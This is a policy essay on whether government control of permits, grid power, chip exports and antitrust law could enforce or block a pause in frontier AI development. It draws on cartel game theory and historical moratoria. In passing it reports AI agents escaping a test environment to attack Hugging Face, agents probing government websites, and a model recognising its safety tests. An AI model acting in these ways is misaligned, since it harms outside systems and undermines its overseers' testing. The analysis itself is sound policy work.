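# How Government Control of Permits, Electricity and Chip Exports Could Enforce or Undermine a Pause in AI Development

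## What a pause on AI development is, and what it depends on

A pause on AI development is a temporary stop to training or improving frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. One company can pause on its own, but an industry-wide pause needs every company at the frontier to stop and stay stopped, even though any of them could win customers, investors and researchers by carrying on. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, and the idea moved into mainstream American politics. Whether a pause could hold depends in large part on what governments control: who may train or release a model, who may build a data center, who gets power from the grid, and where chipmakers may sell their most advanced chips.

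Developers create a model by training it, which means running a very large computation over data and practice tasks to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. They improve an existing model by training it further. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Training and inference both use compute, or computing capacity, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The same chips can largely do either job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses invented figures to illustrate how one company might divide its compute: 64 percent for research on capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers, and the remaining 17 percent for safeguards, other research and idle time.

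A pause applies to the computing power that companies use for research, not to what they use to serve customers. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while the public kept using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. This distinction is difficult for a government to apply, because it can't tell from outside what a chip or a megawatt is being used for.

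### Pause, pacing and moratorium

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. It had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI made this decision on its own, and the pause applied only to its own work. In an industry-wide pause, all its rivals would have to stop at the same time.

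Pacing means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Larsen and Dean, for example, propose that a company put at most 15 percent of its compute into capabilities and the rest into serving customers, safeguards and safety research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. They do not think a year is enough, and they want governments to use it to build something more durable.

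Some definitions of pacing are conditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Policy would push a company's resources towards inference and new applications, or towards safer research, only if the company crossed a threshold. Under that definition, a government could have a pacing policy for years without slowing anything, because no company had crossed a threshold.

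A moratorium is a legal ban on an activity for a set or open-ended period. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas in November 2026, had campaigned for a halt to new data center projects until the state adopts tougher rules for them. Mint's *US midterms 2026* calls this a "pause", but it differs from a pause in AI development because every data center already running in Texas could keep training frontier models. A moratorium is a pause in AI development only if it bans the training itself. A moratorium on construction contributes to a pause indirectly, if at all, by limiting the compute that companies will have later.

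### Three ways to pace

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), policy analyst Anton Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and divides it into three types. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they develop further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He thinks pacing can last only if it combines all three in sequence.

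Larsen and Dean's cap is an input limit. Leicht writes that such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. A company under a cap has a strong incentive to classify research as something else, so Larsen and Dean pair the cap with regular disclosures of how each company uses its compute and an independent auditor to verify them.

Amodei's idea of checkpoints is a form of safety gate. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes it, a model that reached a capability threshold, meaning a measured level of ability, could not advance or go into use until its developer had shown evidence of specific safety properties. Tying progress to risk rewards caution. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of companies that agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient,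 because doing so lowers each company's assessed risk. The same piece concedes that risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or botch it. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested in around half of its safety tests, which makes good behavior in those tests weak evidence that a model should pass a gate.

One example of a speed limit is a rule that Anthropic has imposed on itself. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains each new model, during which its researchers may not use that model to work on the capabilities of the next. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Outsiders would need access to the company's internal work to check whether staff follow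 the rule, and Amodei has promised that access to a team of third-party evaluators.

The three types therefore call for different powers. A government can crudely impose an input limit from outside the company by withholding chips, building permits or electricity. To impose gates or speed limits, it needs authority over the model itself, and inspectors or records to find out what happens inside the company.

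### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared the same month.

On September 12 Amodei cited the incident, along with the acceleration of recursive self-improvement, and proposed three steps:

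1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the plan the same day, and Kinský's *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. President Trump resisted, and his adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" without asking anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

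The Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, according to Exame's *Como as big techs fizeram a pauta da campanha democrata no Congresso* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Truthout's *Activists Hope Midterm Wins Set the Stage for Renewed Energy and Climate* reports that they also gained a majority of governorships. Data centers were a campaign issue and the subject of 41 ballot measures, but Exame cautions that the results do not show how much AI mattered to voters relative to their other worries.

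The Democrats' election victory did less to change federal law than its size suggests. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts them at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he thinks would be hard to get without weaker rules. The governorships may matter sooner, since states have a large say over data centers and electricity.

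### Desirable, agreed, enforceable

Arguments about a pause often confuse whether it would be good with whether companies would agree to it and whether anyone could enforce it. Amodei does this in his November follow-up essay, which mostly sets out principles for legislation, when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that phrase and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also mixed these questions on September 8, when he said, according to the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this is plainly wrong, since American companies can pause regardless of what China does. Bessent presumably meant that pausing alone would be unwise, which is a claim about desirability that depends on a forecast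 that China won't agree to pause.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a pause is desirable, and part of their disagreement is about how long it would need to last. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate with China. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone would end too soon.

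What it takes to sustain a pause depends heavily on how long it has to last. Anthropic acted on its own when it postponed pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A pause of several years would have to survive changes of government, the arrival of new chips and pressure from impatient investors. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the common doubt that, although a pause may be feasible in principle, the United States and China each fear falling behind too much to sustain one.

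Whether companies would agree to a pause depends on their incentives. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them believe a slowdown would be safer, because a rival may release something better in any week it holds back. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute is more pessimistic. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, she says a slowdown is possible "in theory" but considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic". She still suggests ways to promote one, including regulation that limits AI companies' access to electricity and water.

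Enforcement can be judged separately from the merits of a pause. For Leicht, supporting pacing means wanting the ability to slow AI if we choose to, and a person might want that ability while hoping never to use it. Someone could also think a pause wise and still fear the means of enforcing it. Amodei wants all American frontier companies regulated because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The article objects that such rules would burden newcomers and protect companies like Anthropic. That may be true, and it would be a drawback of enforcement, but it isn't evidence that enforcement would fail. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes between the evaluators in Amodei's plan, who bind the company that makes the promise, and the industry-wide and global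 steps, in which the state acts to bind its competitors.

### From chip factory to released model

We can see more clearly what the state can do if we follow a frontier model from its beginnings and ask who could block it at each stage. The example here is an American developer that trains in the United States.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The governments that can restrict chip production are therefore mainly outside the United States. The Dutch government licenses the export of advanced machines, and Taiwan's government has power over the factories on its territory. The US government also has some control, because it applies its export rules to some foreign products made with American technology. Restrictions on production take effect slowly, because they reduce the supply of future chips without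 affecting those already in use.

The national government controls exports of finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, can refuse an export license, which is the official permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. Our developer doesn't need a license to buy chips for a site at home, so this power restrains its foreign rivals but not the developer. The effect on rivals may be large. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Such renting limits what export controls can do, because a company can use chips it never imports.

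Next the developer needs a site for the chips, and authority over sites is mostly local. A county or city can refuse zoning approval or a building permit. State agencies can withhold environmental permits, and a state legislature can impose a moratorium like the one Hinojosa proposed. These bodies can refuse without holding any view about AI risk, and most object to noise, water use or electricity bills. But their authority ends at their borders, so a developer that one county turns away can try another.

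A data center of this size also needs interconnection, the approved physical connection to the grid. A utility or grid operator, which may be a private company, usually makes the immediate decision. State utility commissions oversee the terms on which utilities serve their customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates most interstate transmission. Unlike control through a building permit, control over electricity continues after the data center opens, because the supplier can curtail a user, or order it to draw less power. But curtailment limits power regardless of whether the data center is training a model or running a chatbot for a hospital. A developer with its own generators can escape part of this control, though it will probably need a state air permit.

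No American authority has to approve a training run, the step a pause would stop. Amodei's November principles would let regulators block training in some cases, but these are only proposals. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts finds that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. So the decision rests with the company, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic each held back. A government could still act quickly without a license system. Leicht expects that politicians who have no clever method ready will use blunt ones, such as shutting down a lab or two or banning recursive self-improvement outright.

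The last stage is release, which some foreign governments regulate. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, as Kinský notes, and China's national regulator requires providers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. Each controls access only to its own market. The United States has no general release license, and even if it had one, refusing it would not pause development. ChinaTalk argues that if companies keep building but hold new models back longer for testing, this "isn't pacing", because capabilities grow just as fast. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI already often keep their most capable models in-house for months. A developer barred from releasing a model could still use it to help build the next one.

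## Whether companies can hold to a pause they agree among themselves

The frontier companies could in principle arrange a pause without the state, simply by promising one another to stop. Many people expect such a promise to fail. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each company gains by defecting, which means breaking the agreement to get an advantage while the others keep it.
2. The others have trouble seeing that it has defected.
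3. When they do see it, they can't punish it enough to make defection a mistake.
4. Companies that never joined catch up while the members hold still.

Economists use nearly the same argument to explain why cartels collapse. A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices up or output down. Companies that agreed to a pause would be holding back AI capabilities to protect the public rather than to overcharge it, but each would face much the same temptation to break the agreement while the others kept it.

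Poor monitoring between companies wouldn't matter if none of them gained by breaking the pause. Even a pause that every member kept could collapse because of outsiders.

### The gain from cheating

Suppose two companies decide every month whether to keep to a pause. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff R of 3. If both race, each gets a payoff P of 1, because they spend heavily and take risks without either pulling ahead. If only one races, it gets a payoff T of 5 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In a single month, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

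But the companies face each other again next month. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other cheating, and from then on races for good. Let k be the number of months before the other company notices. Let d be the weight that a company puts on next month compared with this one, so that with d = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. A company that keeps its word gets 3 every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets 5 for k months and 1 a month after that, which is worth

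[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Keeping the pact pays at least as well as cheating if

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other company notices after one month, restraint holds as long as d is at least 0.5. If it takes four months, d must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes a year, about 0.94.

Impatience alone is unlikely to break a private pact. A company with a monthly d of 0.84 would value a dollar a year from now at about 12 cents, and very few investors are that impatient. But d also has to cover the chance that the game ends. If executives think there is a one-in-five chance each month that somebody takes an unbeatable lead, d can't be above 0.8, and a pact with a four-month detection lag fails even if every member is perfectly patient. A pact therefore becomes more fragile as its members come to believe the race is nearly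 over.

### Whether rivals would notice

George Stigler's 1964 paper *A Theory of Oligopoly* focused on how colluding firms detect cheating, whereas earlier economists had mostly studied how firms agree on a price. Any member can secretly offer a customer a discount, and the other members, who see only that customers are leaving, have to work out whether they have been cheated or unlucky. Stigler concluded that collusion works best where a buyer, typically a government, opens sealed bids in public and reads out each bidder's price, because then a firm can't win business by cheating without the others finding out.

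Companies train models in private, so rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, which may be months after training. A company that cheats to win customers has to sell the resulting model fairly soon, so the delay before rivals find out is short. A company that cheats to use the model in its own research can keep it secret for much longer, and people who want a pause worry most about this kind of cheating.

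On the other hand, Stigler found that cartel agreements are easier to police when there are few sellers, and only about half a dozen companies are at the frontier. Their staff also change employers and talk, which makes cheating harder to hide. But suspicion alone can end a pact. A company might release a surprisingly good model that it trained before the pause, or find a clever way to get more out of an old one. If its rivals mistake this for cheating and start racing, the pact ends even though nobody broke it. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in a 1984 model of cartels that price wars can start this way.

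### Whether rivals could punish

The only punishment in the game above is a return to racing, which hurts the punishers as much as the cheat because everyone's payoff drops from 3 to 1. In the game, the cheat also loses its advantage once the others start racing. This is roughly right for a firm that secretly cut its prices, but an AI developer that secretly trained a better model still has that model after the others resume racing.

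Suppose the cheat's head start gives it 2 a month instead of 1 after its rivals find out. The condition becomes d^k ≥ 2/3, so with a four-month lag d must be at least 0.90. If the cheat gets 3 or more a month at that stage, the pact fails however patient the companies are, because cheating always leaves a company better off than keeping to the pause.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that rivals have been able to close a lead fairly quickly. Recursive self-improvement could change that, since a company with the better model would also improve faster. There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks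 about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's announcements, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, not working alone. The premise that rivals can't punish a company for cheating is therefore weak if the future resembles the past few years, but it would be strong if AI began to do AI research on its own.

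### Companies outside the pact

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to provide things that benefit all their members, because each member can enjoy the benefit without contributing. They succeed if someone coerces the members, or if those who contribute get a reward that others don't, which Olson called a selective incentive. Small groups do better because each member has more at stake and the others notice when one doesn't contribute. The frontier companies are a small group, so this part of Olson's theory suggests that a pact among them is more likely to hold.

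But he made an exception for firms in a market. A cartel needs nearly every competitor to join, because a firm outside can expand at the members' expense, and a firm that knows this can demand a lot in return for joining. Evidence on cartels supports him. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels and found that cartels last about five years on average and that many break down almost at once. Cheating ends some of them, but entry by new firms and the difficulty of revising the agreement when conditions change are bigger problems.

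In the game, companies outside the agreement lower R by taking customers from members who hold back. If R falls from 3 to 2, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.75, and with a four-month lag d must be at least 0.93. If R falls to 1, members do no better by pausing than by racing. How soon that happens depends on how far behind the outsiders start, and Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind. Outsiders are therefore a serious threat to a pause that lasts years, but only a minor one to a six-week pause.

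Amodei thinks a selective incentive already exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had swayed them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In response to this admission, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. Both effects could be real, but adopting a practice that wins recruits may demand far less of a company than stopping a training run, so Amodei's account gives little reason to think that recruitment would keep companies in a pause.

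### What a state penalty changes

A company that cheats while the others comply gains T − R, or 2 a month. The government can outweigh that gain by imposing an expected penalty of more than 2 a month. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if inspectors catch a cheat in one month out of four, the fine for each month of cheating has to be more than 8.

Unlike the threat of retaliation, a fine leaves a company worse off for cheating even in the first month, so the company doesn't need to be patient and its rivals don't need to be willing to race in response. The company doesn't even need to trust them. If the other company cheats, joining in brings 1 minus a penalty of more than 2, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back. The state still has to catch cheating often enough, and it can't fine a company beyond its reach. It also has to keep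 the fine in proportion to the value of leading. If that value goes up tenfold and the fine stays the same, companies will cheat and pay the fine.

### If racing also endangers the racer

The best objection to this argument is that it assumes the wrong payoffs for the companies. If executives believe that an out-of-control model could ruin their own company, or kill them, then cheating is worth less than 5 to them. Suppose this danger lowers T, the payoff from cheating, by 2.5 a month. T is then 2.5, below the 3 that a company gets from shared restraint, so a company that trusts the others has no reason to cheat, even without the fine.

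Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. The difficulty is that racing can still be the best response to a rival that races. With the payoffs used here, which are still 1 for each company if both race and 0 for a company left behind, a company should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will. Members of such a pact need good information about each other more than they need punishments.

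It isn't clear that the heads of the companies see their own work this way. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A player in an assurance game would say the same, but it also implies he doesn't think the condition for stopping has been met. An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and think the danger lies mostly in the carelessness of other companies, so that building it first looks like a safety measure. Every member also has to share the fear, because one who thinks the risk is nonsense still sees a payoff of 5.

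### The companies that stopped on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused, delayed or withheld work in 2026 without a promise from anyone else to do the same. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its biggest run stayed paused until August 28, according to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra*. In late September, it paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, according to the Associated Press. It also announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced on November 30, runs from November to January, or longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then.

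In a plain prisoner's dilemma, no company would pause. These pauses therefore support the objection and count against the claim that a company always gains by racing ahead. They are weaker evidence that a pact would hold. A legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a firm in that position has reason to stop and fix its security even if it doesn't care about the wider danger. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence, because Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it. But the delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, and those weights are Anthropic's most valuable property.

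The cost of the delay is also hard to estimate. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining major indexes that same day, which forces index funds to buy, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished a chatbot but did not release it, because Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

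If Anthropic had promised its rivals the six-week delay, they could not have verified it, Tech Trenches argues, because no outsider had seen the original November date or would see the run begin. Anthropic has started to work with embedded evaluators, who might be able to confirm the dates, but rivals would still have to rely on the evaluators' account. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed in October, in which the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and for that reason Tech Trenches, though critical of Anthropic, believes that some delay did occur. If that is right, securities law made this pause more credible than anything the companies had arranged among themselves.

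Anthropic's longer-term promises have been less stable. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to hold back models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and Amodei hoped competitors would follow. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one Anthropic would never have to keep.

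That seems too harsh on me-too promises, which a sincere player in an assurance game would offer. Still, a rival can't easily tell a sincere revision from a convenient one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such vague early commitments as first attempts for companies to try out and improve. This may be a good way to learn about risk, but it is a poor basis for a pact because a company can rewrite its promise whenever it would otherwise have to break it.

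### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once stopped a promising line of research by agreement. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Its eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and splicing DNA from animal viruses into DNA that can copy itself. This moratorium had no legal backing. It lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with graded safety precautions and kept a few experiments off limits. Berg, who was not a neutral judge, later recalled that researchers had observed it universally. The moratorium is generally regarded as a success.

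Several of the premises did not hold in this case. Biologists earned credit by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment had to disclose it to get that credit, much as a bidder in Stigler's public auctions has to reveal its price. The experiments had little immediate commercial value. Some of the feared infections would have struck the laboratory's own staff first, which made the pause an assurance game for many of those involved. The pause also lasted only about seven months.

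Research funders also backed the 1974 moratorium. The letter asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's academic biology, to set up a committee and write guidelines. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to hold off. A laboratory that ignored the moratorium would soon have had to ask for money from an agency that was drafting the rules. In 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. That condition came only after the moratorium had ended, and it's hard to know how many scientists held back in 1974 with their next grant in mind. The case therefore doesn't show whether the agreement would have held without the funders' backing.

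Later events suggest that the temptation mattered. By 1977 research groups were competing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value, and Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no NIH money. Frontier AI developers are in that position today. They depend on private investors, and Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public, so no single funder can enforce an AI pause the way the NIH could enforce its guidelines on the biologists it funded.

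### Coordinated Pausing, a scheme from 2023

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a private scheme three years before the events of 2026. Under it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to make biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The developer or a third party then notifies the other companies, which do the same with their similar models. All the companies investigate, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting a safety threshold.

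A pause with a trigger has advantages over an open-ended one. It would probably be rare and fairly short, and the companies would learn of the danger at the same time, which is what players in an assurance game need. Alaga and Schuett also cite a suggestion that developers plan ahead for how to use the idle computing power, which would make a pause cheaper. They report a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this doesn't show that a lab would pause its own work.

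The scheme's weak point is that it depends on the company with the most to lose. That company is the first to know the results, and it has to decide that its own model has failed and then tell its competitors. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. They also say that by default nobody monitors or enforces anything, so the scheme would rely on goodwill.

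"Coordinated Pausing" proposes four versions of its scheme, which partly address the problem of getting companies to comply. The first relies on public pressure. In the second, developers make a formal agreement, and if it is legally binding, a company that breaks it might be liable for breach of contract. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers. This would shorten the delay before a failure is known, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the company to report it. The fourth makes testing and pausing legal requirements, backed by fines. Each version that works on a reluctant company involves the state more, since even a contract needs a court to enforce it, and courts may refuse to enforce one that breaks antitrust law.

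### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding".

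The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which opens with the signatories' belief that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This makes each company answerable for itself, but in a pause each would also need a right to hold the others to the agreement.

They then say that they "believe" each company "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines this wording. Its writer used to work at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks. The agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The writer says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should"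 from such an agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had breached them.

The first layer is "robust internal controls" to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and ensure it doesn't hack into systems in unintended ways. Because it applies during training as well as deployment, this is the clause closest to a pause. But it includes no capability threshold and no duty to stop if the monitoring finds something alarming. The AI governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky complains, according to Nautilus, that terms such as "alignment" have no definition or measure.

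Under the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems. Under the third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. The company presumably decides what is intended, so an auditor could honestly report that every control worked as designed while the model grew more dangerous. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and to decide whether to publish the results, according to 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026). If a company kept its results private, its rivals would learn nothing from the audit, and k would stay as long as before.

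The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors. The committee could stop a reckless chief executive, but its members answer to the company's shareholders, not to the other signatories.

The former CFIUS official could find only one "will", which comes after the four layers, where the signatories say their companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that is a promise to talk. The closing lines are a little firmer than this criticism allows, since the signatories add that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. I would count that as a promise, but only to have controls and audits.

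The accord doesn't commit its signatories to pause or slow down, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out at the time. It includes something like the testing and repairs in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but none of its provisions for stopping work, warning rivals or waiting for permission to resume. It also states no consequence for companies that break it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign.

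The accord can't show that companies would break a pause agreement, because they didn't make one. It shows how little they jointly committed to in writing two weeks after several of their leaders had called for pacing, and alongside a president who opposed pacing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves the companies free to define their own oversight. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress codified them word for word, regulators could punish a company for having no auditor but could not enforce a pause.

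## How a government can block or undo a pause agreed by companies

If the companies behind the White House Accord had written a real pause into it, they might have broken the law. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pact harder to cheat on, but they also make it easier to challenge as a cartel. In the United States, the Justice Department, a state or anyone who pays for a chatbot can bring that challenge. The federal government can also push for speed more directly by dropping a supplier that holds back, ordering companies to serve it first, or trying to override state laws that a pause could depend on. The Trump administration used or threatened all of these in 2026, though never against an actual pause.

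### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts enforce the ban only against unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained competition.

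A company that stops training on its own hasn't agreed with anyone, so section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply to the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in 2026. It wouldn't apply even if every company stopped in the same week, as long as each had only watched the others and decided for itself. But companies can form an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to one another.

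Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing their harms and benefits to competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could be treated as illegal per se, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits as illegal per se. The Court still used the rule of reason in that case, because college football can't exist unless the competing teams agree on some rules. AI companies would struggle to make the same claim, because they have sold competing models for years without agreeing on a pace.

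### Safety as a defense

The companies would presumably defend a pause as protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a defense of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics kept engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger lives. Without examining whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that this policy "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

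Felstead sees some room to treat frontier AI differently, because its dangers may be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who neither buy nor sell it. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. The two cases differ mainly in scale, and it's hard to predict how much weight a judge would give that.

The Justice Department's 1969 case against the carmakers is a closer parallel to an AI pause, because it concerned the pace of research rather than prices. The Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of agreeing, from 1953, that none would get ahead of the others in pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. The state then approved devices from outside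 suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own controls a year earlier than they had said they could.

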